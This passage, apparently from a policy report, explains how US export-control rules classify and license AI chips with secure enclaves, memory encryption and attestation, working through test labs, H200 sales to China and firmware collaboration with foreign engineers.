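The first, 5A003.a, covers communications cable systems that use mechanical, electrical or electronic means to detect secret intrusion. An example would be a fiber-optic line between two data centers that raises an alarm when someone bends the fiber to tap it. The control applies only to physical protection of the line, so it doesn't cover software that looks for suspicious network traffic.

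The second, 5A003.b, covers items specially designed or modified to reduce "compromising emanations", stray signals that an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct data. It applies only where the reduction goes beyond what health, safety or electromagnetic interference standards require. This excludes ordinary shielding that keeps a server from interfering with radios, but the control might cover shielding that stops an attacker from reading an AI chip's secret keys through its radio emissions, even if the shield contains no electronics.

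ENC does not cover these items because they are not under the special encryption controls. Both controls remain, though the bureau revised 5A003 again in February 2023, along with 15 other entries, according to *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List* (2023).

Tamper resistance has no entry of its own in the information-security part of the list. The 1998 Wassenaar text and the US texts of 2008 and 2012 do not mention it, and the 2016 rewrite did not add it. The closest entry, 5A003.a, covers only communications cable systems. It does not cover secure chips, even though some have a fine wire mesh that detects drilling much as an alarmed cable detects intrusion.

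Before 2016, a tamper-resistant casing without encryption could have fallen under 5A992.b, a catch-all entry for security equipment not listed elsewhere. That entry had only anti-terrorism controls, so it restricted exports to only a handful of countries. The 2016 rewrite deleted the entry and moved its products to another suitable entry or to EAR99, according to *EAR CCL Category 5 Part 2 Update List* (2016). Such a casing is now most likely EAR99.

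An entry in another category or on the munitions list may still cover the casing because of the equipment it is built for, such as a missile's guidance computer. A listed AI chip also stays on the list when it is put inside an unlisted casing.

### A laboratory ships its test rig, then its report

Suppose a laboratory in California tests the secure enclave of an AI chip for a customer in Japan. Such testing is now part of the chip trade because US rules require laboratories in the United States to test certain AI chips bound for China. The laboratory builds a rig that feeds data into the enclave, measures the chip's responses and power use, and checks that the rest of the machine can't read the data. It then sells the rig to the customer.

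The rig's classification depends on the chip's. If the enclave's encryption brings the chip under 5A002, a rig made solely to validate that encryption is very probably measuring equipment under 5B002.b. If the chip only signs statements about its software, its cryptography is authentication, which the main encryption test excludes. The rig would then have no listed function to validate, so 5B002.b would not apply. A rig designed to extract the enclave's keys might instead belong in 5A004 with other tools that attack systems.

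If 5B002 applies, the national security controls require a license for Japan unless an exception is available. In 2008, none of the exceptions specific to listed items was available for 5B002. By 2012, License Exception ENC could be used for some 5B002 equipment, and today it would probably cover this sale once the laboratory had met its conditions. The laboratory would still have to check the customer and the intended use under the catch-all controls.

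If the laboratory keeps the rig and sends only a written report, 5B002 does not cover the report, because it is not measuring equipment. This holds even if a listed rig produced every number in it. The report could still contain technology under 5E002, the entry for know-how.

A certificate or a table of scores would normally fall outside 5E002, because the customer learns that the enclave passed 38 of 40 tests but not how to build one that passes. It is most likely EAR99 and could go to an ordinary Japanese customer without a license.

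The answer may change if the report describes the faulty circuit behind the two failures and explains how to fix it, because that information could be "required" for developing an enclave that reaches the controlled level of encryption. Detailed plans for the rig could also be controlled, as know-how for producing 5B002 equipment. Including these details would make the report more useful but also more likely to need a license or an exception.

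A phone call after delivery needs the same care. Under a note to 5E002 in the 2012 list, technical assistance that draws on US technology can need authorization if the adviser means to help someone develop or produce controlled encryption products, even if the encryption algorithm is public. A laboratory engineer can fairly safely read out the scores, but may be exporting technology by talking the customer's designers through a repair.

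The laboratory can make this easier by putting the results in one document and the repair advice in another, so that only the second needs a close review. It could also publish the findings, which would generally take them outside the regulations. But the customer may object, and if chips in use still have the flaw, publication would also help attackers.

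## Classifying a secure enclave under the encryption rules

The main US encryption entry, 5A002, covers some chips with secure enclaves but not others, depending mostly on what the chip uses cryptography for. Most commercial enclaves encrypt data to keep it secret, which can bring a chip under the entry, and also sign statements about the chip, which generally does not.

### How an enclave uses cryptography

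An AI company that runs its model on a rented server may want to use the server's processor to hide the model from the data center and check which software is running.

The first step in hiding the model is encrypting memory, because a processor keeps most of its working data in separate chips, where an intruder or a dishonest administrator could read it. A circuit in the processor encrypts whatever the enclave sends to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so anyone who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Designers typically use the AES cipher with a 128-bit or 256-bit key, which the processor generates itself and never releases.

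The processor also holds longer-lived keys. The factory puts a secret value in each chip, and the chip derives other keys from it, such as one for signing and one for encrypting files that only the same enclave can reopen. Programs on the machine can have the chip use these keys but can't read them.

Attestation then works roughly as follows:

1. As the enclave loads a program, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
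2. The model's owner sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private signing key.
4. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against the program that should be running.

After this check, the two sides usually agree on a new secret key, and the owner sends the model over an encrypted connection. These steps go beyond attestation and can change the chip's classification.

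### Does the chip keep data secret?

Paragraph 5A002.a covers certain items designed or modified to use "cryptography for data confidentiality". In the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the phrase means any digital cryptographic function except these:

- authentication
- digital signatures
- data integrity, which means detecting changes to data
- non-repudiation, which stops a signer from later denying a signature
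- digital rights management, including running copy-protected software
- encryption in support of entertainment, mass commercial broadcasts or medical records management
- key management in support of any of the above

Attestation fits these exclusions well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, including the origin or content of a message. A chip that signs a statement about its own software helps an outsider do this. The fingerprint is a data integrity check, and looking after the signing key is key management for a signature. If a chip does nothing else with cryptography, 5A002.a does not cover it and it may be EAR99, according to BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*.

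Memory encryption has no exclusion of its own. The definition of authentication allows encryption of passwords, PINs and similar data to prevent unauthorized access, but not of files or text in general. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are very different from passwords and PINs, so encrypting them probably doesn't count as authentication.

The exclusion for digital rights management seems a closer fit. BIS's guidance applies it to encryption that verifies someone's right to use software, and the examples include preventing software theft. An enclave that stops a data center from copying a model does something similar. The argument is plausible for a chip that can decrypt only a vendor's licensed models, but weak for a general-purpose enclave, because the same circuit will encrypt a customer's prompts, payroll or military plans. The guidance does not discuss AI models,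 so a company that wants to rely on this exclusion should probably ask BIS for a ruling first.

### Is the encryption strong enough to count?

The encryption must also use a "described security algorithm", a term defined mostly by key length. For a symmetric cipher such as AES, in which both sides use the same key, the key must be longer than 56 bits. The thresholds for public-key methods are 512 bits for RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman and 112 bits for elliptic curves. Three families of post-quantum algorithms, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, have no minimum key length, so a chip that exchanges keys with a method such as Kyber meets this test.

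A 128-bit AES key has about 4.7 billion trillion times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so any modern enclave that encrypts memory far exceeds the 56-bit threshold. A manufacturer could avoid the entry by using a 56-bit key, but attackers can break such keys, which would defeat the purpose of the enclave.

Key length does not matter if the chip uses cryptography only to sign data. Attestation keys often use elliptic curves of 256 or 384 bits, well above the 112-bit threshold, but the key-length thresholds apply only to cryptography that keeps data secret.

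### Encryption that stays locked until activation

5A002.a covers encryption that is ready to use, already activated, or can be activated without a secure mechanism. It excludes encryption that can be unlocked only by secure "cryptographic activation", a mechanism that the manufacturer provides and ties to one item or to one customer's items. Examples include license keys based on serial numbers and digitally signed certificates.

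Suppose the manufacturer ships the server processor with memory encryption off, and the customer can turn it on only with a certificate the manufacturer signs for that chip. Under *Cryptographic Activation*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 5A002.a does not cover the chip until the customer activates the encryption. But if the customer could turn it on with a setting in the start-up menu, or with a password that works on every chip, 5A002.a would cover the chip from the start. The guidance does not explain how hard an activation mechanism must be to bypass before it counts as secure. The manufacturer must be able to show BIS the details on request.

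The certificate is listed separately. Entry 5A002.b covers "cryptographic activation tokens", which turn an unlisted item into a listed one or add listed encryption to an item already on the list, and 5D002.b covers tokens in software form. Emailing the certificate to a customer abroad is therefore an export of a listed item. Locking the encryption mostly delays the control until the manufacturer sends the certificate. That delay could still help a company that wants to ship one chip everywhere and turn on encryption only for buyers it has checked.

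Permanently blocked cryptography is simpler to classify. Under BIS's guidance, 5A002.a does not control cryptography that nobody can use. For example, a manufacturer could put an encryption circuit in every chip and permanently disable it in some of them.

### Is a processor a listed kind of item?

The last test is what kind of item the chip is. 5A002.a has four groups:

- a.1: items with information security as a primary function
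- a.2: digital communication and networking equipment
- a.3: computers, other items that mainly store or process information, and their components
- a.4: other items, if the encryption supports a secondary function and a built-in part performs it that the information-security entries would cover on its own

A processor easily meets this test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* lists key storage and "trusted computing" as examples of information security, which would put a dedicated security chip in a.1. A server processor with an enclave falls under a.3. The "specially designed" releases are unlikely to help, because the entry presumes that any component that provides the functions needed for information security is specially designed.

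The entry covers an item in one of the four groups only if the item also uses encryption to keep data secret, so the words "trusted computing" do not extend it to every attestation chip.

Note 4 used to exempt items whose primary function was not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) added it to the Export Administration Regulations in June 2010, adopting changes that the Wassenaar states had agreed to in December 2009. The current list has no Note 4, and the four groups now serve the same purpose. Neither version excludes a server processor, which is a computer component.

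Under the encryption rules, a machine that contains a secure enclave can be easier to export if its encryption supports the machine's main function rather than an extra feature. In BIS's example, a vending machine sends encrypted messages when it runs out of soda. 5A002.a does not cover the machine because its main purpose is to sell drinks and the encryption only supports that. A hospital scanner with an enclave to protect its diagnostic model would probably also fall outside 5A002.a. But if the scanner also had a separate messaging system for staff, and a listed security chip encrypted the messages, the encryption would support a secondary function and 5A002.a.4 could apply.

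BIS also accepts that some chips are specialized enough to fall outside the groups. A general Wi-Fi chip is covered, but a chip that lets a utility meter communicate only with certain meter readers "could be outside". A security chip for one type of factory robot might be outside for a similar reason.

Note 2 to the entry has ten further exclusions. Most, such as those for smart cards, banking equipment and cordless phones, are of little use to an AI chip company. One covers connected civil devices that encrypt only sensor data such as temperature or physical location, but not general-purpose computing. The exclusion for general-purpose computers and servers is more useful. It applies if the machine's security functions use only published or commercial cryptographic standards and are built into a mass-market processor. A server with an enclave can therefore fall outside 5A002.a because its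 processor is sold on the mass market.

### Three versions of the same chip

The table applies the four tests to three versions of the server processor, all of which sign attestations. It assumes that none is a mass-market product.

| Test | Signs attestations only | Also encrypts memory | Encrypts memory after secure activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret? | No | Yes | Yes, once unlocked |
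| Strong enough? | Does not matter | Yes, with 128-bit AES | Yes, with 128-bit AES |
| Usable, or easy to activate? | Does not matter | Yes | Not while locked |
| Listed kind of item? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Outside 5A002.a | Inside 5A002.a | Outside while locked, inside once unlocked |

The signing chip falls outside 5A002.a only if it does nothing but sign. If it also sets up an encrypted connection to receive a model, or encrypts files for storage, it keeps data secret and 5A002.a probably covers it. 5A002.a probably also covers the chip if it contains an encryption circuit that the manufacturer's software never uses but a customer's software could.

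A signing chip also offers less protection, because it can show which program the enclave loaded but may not stop an administrator from reading the memory afterward. A designer could add a circuit that detects changes to memory, and the chip would still fall outside 5A002.a because data integrity is one of the exclusions. That would suit an inspector who only needs to know what software a chip is running, but not a company that needs to keep its model weights secret.

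An item outside 5A002.a can still fall under other entries. Chips fast enough to meet the AI chip thresholds have their own entries, and a chip listed under the encryption rules that meets those thresholds moves into a .z paragraph, which has tighter limits on license exceptions.

### The mass-market route

Consumer products have an easier route through Note 3, the Cryptography Note. A product qualifies if:

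- shops or websites sell it to the public from stock, without restriction
- users can't easily change its cryptography
- users can install it without much help from the supplier
- the supplier will give the authorities details on request

The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. BIS can consider quantity, price, the skill needed, typical customers and how the supplier sells the product.

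A laptop processor with an enclave should pass the mass-market test if shops stock it. A data-center processor with the same encryption circuit may fail because its manufacturer negotiates prices privately and sells only to large customers.

Parts made for an existing mass-market product can also qualify, but only if information security is not their primary function. This helps an ordinary processor with an enclave more than a dedicated security chip, which would have to meet the retail conditions itself.

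After the required classification step, a mass-market chip moves from 5A002 to 5A992.c, which carries only anti-terrorism controls unless the chip also reaches the AI chip thresholds. The manufacturer can normally classify the chip without waiting for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and then list it in an annual report. The BIS guidance page *License Exception ENC* still includes mass-market chips among products that can go through a formal classification request, but the December 2025 text of the rule requires that request only for chips outside the mass market.

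### What License Exception ENC requires

Exporting a chip classified under 5A002 requires a license for every destination except Canada, unless a license exception applies. License Exception ENC usually applies, but its conditions depend on the product. The table follows the December 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* and omits products that reach the AI chip thresholds. "Close allies" means the countries listed in Supplement No. 3 to that part.

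| Product | What the exporter files | When exports can begin | Who still needs a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished server outside the mass market | Annual self-classification report | Immediately | Buyers in embargoed countries |
| Chip or cryptographic library outside the mass market | Classification request | Immediately to close allies, after 30 days elsewhere | Buyers in embargoed countries |
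| Chip with encryption customized for a buyer, or that the user can easily change | Classification request and sales reports twice a year | Immediately to close allies, after 30 days elsewhere | Also government buyers outside the close allies |
| Ordinary encryption know-how under 5E002 | Classification request and sales reports twice a year | Immediately to close allies, after 30 days elsewhere | Also government buyers outside the close allies, and all buyers in Country Group D:1, which includes China |

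Classifying a chip can thus take longer than classifying the server that contains it. The server manufacturer can classify its product and ship it the same day, while the chip manufacturer has to file a request and may have to wait a month. The rule does not include a reason, but officials may want to see chips and libraries first because they can add strong encryption to many other products.

ENC also covers some exports without any filing. A US company can send items to its foreign subsidiaries. It can also send them to private companies headquartered in close allies, if those companies will use them to develop new products. Foreign employees, contractors and interns can receive encryption code and know-how from the company for internal work. This removes much of the deemed-export problem for a commercial safety team, except for nationals of embargoed countries such as Iran. The provision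 refers to employees of a "U.S. company", so a university laboratory should check whether it qualifies.

### The 30-day request and Fort Meade

To request a classification, the company fills in a technical questionnaire about the product's encryption and submits it online. The 30 days start when BIS's system registers a complete request. If BIS has not objected by the end of the 30 days, the company can begin exporting to the remaining eligible buyers. BIS can put the request on hold if it needs more information, and time on hold does not count toward the 30 days. If BIS asks a technical question, the company has 14 days to answer and can ask for 14 more.

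Patches, new releases and name changes do not require a new request. An increase in key length needs only a short report before export, so a company could move from 128-bit to 256-bit AES without waiting. A new algorithm generally requires a new request, so adding post-quantum encryption to the next version of a chip would usually mean another 30-day wait.

The ENC Encryption Request Coordinator reviews all requests and reports. The coordinator's office is at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. Until the 2010 rule, companies had to file separate requests with the coordinator and BIS. They still send their annual and twice-yearly reports to both offices.

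The review may make some foreign customers uneasy, since an agency that breaks codes can see a technical description of the chip's encryption. Unlike the Clipper scheme, the rule does not require a weakness or a backdoor, but a company that sells an enclave as protection from governments may have to explain this to its customers.

### Which government buyers face limits

The limits on government buyers are narrower than exporters might expect. After the 30 days, a company can sell its standard security chip to a ministry in Brazil without an individual license, but it needs a license if the ministry wants its own cipher in the chip.

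The same limit applies to chips whose users can easily change the cryptography. Engineers sometimes want this flexibility so that a chip's owner can quickly replace a broken cipher. A chip whose cryptography only the manufacturer can change, through a signed update, would be easier to export to governments.

BIS's definition of a government buyer includes public universities and government research institutes, but not banks, telecommunications companies or public hospitals. So a public university in Brazil that ordered a custom enclave for research would be a government buyer.

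A separate rule covers network equipment and components that encrypt long-distance traffic at a combined 250 megabits per second or more, which is slow for a link between AI data centers. It would not apply to a chip that encrypts only its own memory. Outside the close allies, "less sensitive" government buyers can receive covered equipment under ENC, but other government buyers need a license. Standards bodies count as less sensitive, while science agencies and most national laboratories do not. Whether a government AI safety institute needs a license might therefore depend on which ministry runs it.

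### Does coverage matter if most exports need no license?

There is a good case that the classification matters little, since ENC is available for most encryption exports. Resellers can rely on the manufacturer's classification. BIS has also dropped some of the paperwork, most recently for certain encryption products, in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). For a large chip company with an export department, the remaining filings are probably a small part of the cost of a new product.

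Classification is harder for a small company because the questionnaire is the same however few chips it sells, and completing it takes someone who understands both the encryption and the rules. Using an open-source cipher does not remove the requirement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the finished product as a new item that needs its own classification. A month's wait can also matter to a startup with one product and a customer in India who wants it soon. A separate exception lets the company send components worth up to $500 per order to many countries, which might cover a few samples.

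If the chip is customized, the company must also file sales reports stating what it sold, how many units and to whom. If a foreign manufacturer outside the close allies builds the chip into a commercial product, the report must include the manufacturer's name and, where known, a technical description of the product, which some customers will not like.

Coverage also gives the government more control later. BIS can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice, and a company that relied on ENC would then need individual licenses. Companies already can't use ENC for a party on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that BIS has been unable to check. For shipments to Hong Kong, they must first obtain a copy of the buyer's import license or a government statement that none is necessary. An EAR99 chip doesn't depend on a license exception, though catch-all controls and embargoes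 still apply.

The encryption rules may hinder AI safety most by restricting how the enclave's design is shared. A foreign government that relies on an enclave's attestations will want to know that the enclave works, and may ask for the source code or engineering documents. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required*, an exporter needs a license to give 5E002 know-how or unpublished encryption source code to a government outside the close allies. Sharing the know-how with buyers in Country Group D:1 requires a license even if they are private companies. A ministry in Brazil could therefore buy the standard chip under ENC, but the manufacturer would need a license before the ministry's engineers could study how the encryption works.

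## AI accelerators with built-in encryption

Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip for training and running AI models, can encrypt a customer's data and sign attestations about its own software. The encryption probably brings it under 5A002, like the enclaves in ordinary server processors. The H200 is also fast enough that the United States would control it even without encryption. Both sets of controls apply, so the security features add conditions for the exporter without removing any.

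### How US rules measure a chip's speed

Entry 3A090 covers the fast chips, and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created both in October 2022 to limit China's use of AI for military purposes. A year later, it simplified 3A090 into paragraph .a, for the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b, for a tier below (BIS, 2023). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, a December 2024 rule added paragraph .c for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

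The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform across all its processing units. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result.

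Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 gives 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model, and TPP leaves the shortcut out. Without it the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion operations or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The H200's TPP is therefore:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Paragraph 3A090.a covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's is more than three times that.

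Some slower data-center chips are also listed because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the exporter counts the whole logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, but not high-bandwidth memory. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 330 square millimeters has a density of 6.06. That puts it in paragraph .a, where the threshold is 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the designers add 10 square millimeters of encryption circuits to the die, the density falls to 5.88 and the chip moves to paragraph .b. The density falls only because the die is larger, regardless of what the added circuits do.

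### The .z paragraphs

A chip with an enclave can fit both 3A090 and 5A002, so its maker might try to choose the less restrictive entry. The 2022 rule addressed this by extending the chip controls to any other listed item that reached the same performance. In 2023 BIS replaced that wording with a new .z paragraph in each of nine entries, five of which cover information security: 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992.

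An item in a .z paragraph is subject to the license requirements of both its original entry and the chip entries. So an H200 classified as 5A002.z needs a license wherever the encryption rules or the chip rules require one.

Under 5A992.z, fast graphics cards with mass-market encryption remain subject to the chip controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285. A note to 3A090 excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeds that limit, so a card like it falls under 5A992.z if it has mass-market encryption.

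Exporters of items classified under .z also have to put ".z" at the start of the item's description in the electronic export filing, whatever the destination and even if the shipment is worth less than $2,500. License applications for these items had to include a purchase order and the combined TPP of all the chips, according to an August 2026 copy of CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*. An order for 1,000 H200s has a combined TPP of 15,832,000. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the purchase order.

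### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send 3A090.a chips, 4A090.a computers and the matching .z items to any country, with exceptions for close allies, and it limited how much computing power many other countries could receive. It also controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

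The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy still had instructions for calculating TPP for countries with a national allocation, a system BIS never enforced.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. In May 2026 the GAO decided that it did, so the press release could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO can't make BIS enforce anything.

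A second problem mattered more to chip sellers. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell AI chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau, or the other countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5), even if the buyer's data center was elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too.

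It had not, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31. The non-enforcement policy covered these chips only if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the same duty applied to the slower .b chips, which the guidance did not discuss.

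In June the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered all items containing .a chips, including those classified under other entries, such as 5A002.z.1.a. So a Chinese-owned data center in Europe could not avoid the license requirement by ordering servers that the seller had classified as encryption products.

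The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The new rule took effect immediately but is open for comment until January 2027. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order. It ended the worldwide license requirement and added one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

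The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control covers 5A002.z and 5A992.z items, and it can apply when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive.

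The table shows how the chip controls now apply to an H200-class chip.

| Buyer | Do the chip controls require a license? |
|---|---|
| French company in France | No, unless it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the limit |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in France | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| American company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No, if the exporter files the required reports |
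| Commercial buyer in China | Yes, with case-by-case review if the chip and the application meet the conditions of January 2026 |

### Which license exceptions remain

The encryption controls still apply to an exporter selling to the French company in the table. According to the 2023 answers, outside Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, a .z item can generally use the same license exceptions as other items in its original entry. The exporter could therefore use License Exception ENC once it met the conditions for that chip.

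For destinations where the chip controls apply, the exceptions are narrower. In 2023 BIS created License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), mainly for consumer chips above the 4,800 threshold and data-center chips in paragraph .b. For a buyer in China, the exporter must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it can ship or needs a license. BIS considers the customer, the quantity and the intended use as well as the chip's specifications. It has since moved the part of NAC that required no notice into a separate exception, ACA.

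An exporter using NAC for a 5A002.z or 5A992.z item must also meet the requirements of ENC. In some cases this means filing both an ENC classification request about the encryption and a NAC notification about the sale. A company that sold the same chip without listed encryption would need only the NAC notification.

The Diffusion Rule added three more exceptions. AIA was for companies in certain allied countries, LPP was for small amounts of computing power, and ACM was for companies that design and make chips. The November 2026 rule kept ACM, according to Morrison Foerster, and deleted AIA and LPP, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. NAC and ACA are older than the Diffusion Rule and probably survived, but an exporter should check the current text before relying on either.

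None of these exceptions would let a company ship H200s to an ordinary commercial data center in China. That takes an individual license.

### Selling the H200 to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its working memory, and often limits how fast it can run a large model.

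The H200 is well inside both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. BIS evidently set the limits to allow particular products.

Case-by-case review doesn't guarantee approval, and the applicant must first meet several conditions. The applicant must show that the sale will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from them. The combined TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau also can't exceed 50% of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to US customers since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

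Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes and obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to customers not named in the application.

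A chip's own security features might help to enforce these conditions. Attestation could help show which software was running, and an enclave could make weights harder to copy. But the rule requires written procedures and a description of the site's physical security. It does not require any technical mechanism in the chip or give the applicant credit for one. BIS can check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, so it could perhaps accept evidence from attestation, but it is not obliged to.

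The last condition is testing by an independent laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States before they can go to China under this policy.

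The rule requires the laboratory to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of connections to other devices, and in-package memory capacity are all at or below the levels in the application. The test is meant to catch a chip that is faster than its maker claimed. The rule doesn't require a test of whether the chip's protection is as strong as claimed, so a chip with a serious flaw in its enclave could pass.

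The laboratory might have to verify a security function if the exporter described it in the application. The laboratory must confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described there, and the four measurements are only examples of what it must confirm. This gives exporters a reason not to mention security functions in their applications.

### Software and know-how for controlled chips

The chip controls also cover some of the software and technical information related to the hardware. Most of this coverage comes from four entries, in addition to the encryption entries 5D002 and 5E002.

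| Entry | What it covers, in outline | Example from a security team's work |
|---|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software specially designed for developing or producing 3A090 chips | A simulator of an unreleased chip, for trying out new firmware |
| 3E001 | Know-how for developing or producing 3A090 chips | Design documents for the chip's processing units |
| 4D090 | Software specially designed for developing or producing 4A090 computers | A program for testing prototype servers |
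| 4E001 | Know-how for 4A090 computers and 4D090 software | Plans showing how a server connects its chips |

3D001 and 3E001 also cover software and know-how for many other listed chips, so the reasons for control depend on the chip.

A security team mostly writes firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, checks what it loads and manages its keys. Finished firmware is not for developing or producing the chip, so it will often fall outside 3D001, but it probably falls under 5D002 if it encrypts data. 5D002 has its own .z paragraph, which is odd because a program has no TPP. That paragraph is best read as covering software that belongs with, or performs the functions of, a security product above the chip thresholds. A company in doubt could ask BIS to classify its program.

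The "required" test for know-how under 3E001 depends on whether the know-how contributes to the chip's speed. An explanation of how an enclave stores its keys doesn't, so it shouldn't fall under 3E001, though it may be controlled as encryption know-how under 5E002.

Security engineers' access to design documents is the harder problem. To encrypt the traffic between a chip and its memory without slowing it down much, they may need to know how the processing units fetch data and how the chip shares work with its neighbors. Some of the documents that explain this could well be "required" for a high TPP. A company can reduce the problem by giving the firmware team a manual of commands and settings, and keeping the design of the processing units in a separate system with its own access list. But engineers looking for security flaws often find them in the details that such a manual leaves out.

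### Writing security firmware with foreign colleagues

Suppose an American chip company employs a Chinese citizen in California to work on an enclave's firmware. The 2023 version of the chip controls excluded deemed exports, so showing the engineer 3E001 design documents did not require a license under those controls. BIS amended the same section in November 2026, so the company would need to confirm that the exclusion still stands. The encryption controls apply separately, but ENC's provision for foreign employees should cover the work. The engineer can therefore probably do the job without an individual license.

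The rules are different if the colleague is abroad, because emailing them the same documents is an ordinary export. Since November 2026, software and technology related to the controlled chips can need a license for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three newly listed countries. An American company's own design office in Penang may qualify for the exemption for US-headquartered firms, subject to reporting, but a Malaysian contractor would not, even if its engineers worked on the same firmware in the same office.

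Remote access to a test machine in the United States could get around this for an outside tester who only sends inputs and reads scores, but it is of little use to someone writing the firmware, who needs the source code. BIS has long held that foreigners who use software on an American server do not receive an export if they can't download it and get no code, license key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November rule narrows that position for large amounts of computing power, but a test bench with a few chips would be far below the limit.

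Security updates for chips already sold may also need a license. The 2022 chip controls left License Exception TSU available for basic operating software and for updates that only correct errors. A company could therefore send a customer a fix for a flaw in the enclave, provided it also met the encryption rules, but a new protective feature might go beyond a correction and need a license.

Commenters on the 2022 rule warned BIS that smaller companies would be unable to follow the details and would restrict legal exports. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, though it simplified the calculations. The warning seems more persuasive for security firmware than for chip sales. A sales department can look up a chip's TPP once, while a firmware team has to make a new judgment each time it shares a design document with someone abroad.

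## Proposals to exempt chips that enforce limits on their own use

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked whether it could ease the rules for chips that limit their own misuse. Researchers have since proposed several designs, but BIS does not appear to have exempted any chip on this basis.

### What BIS asked for

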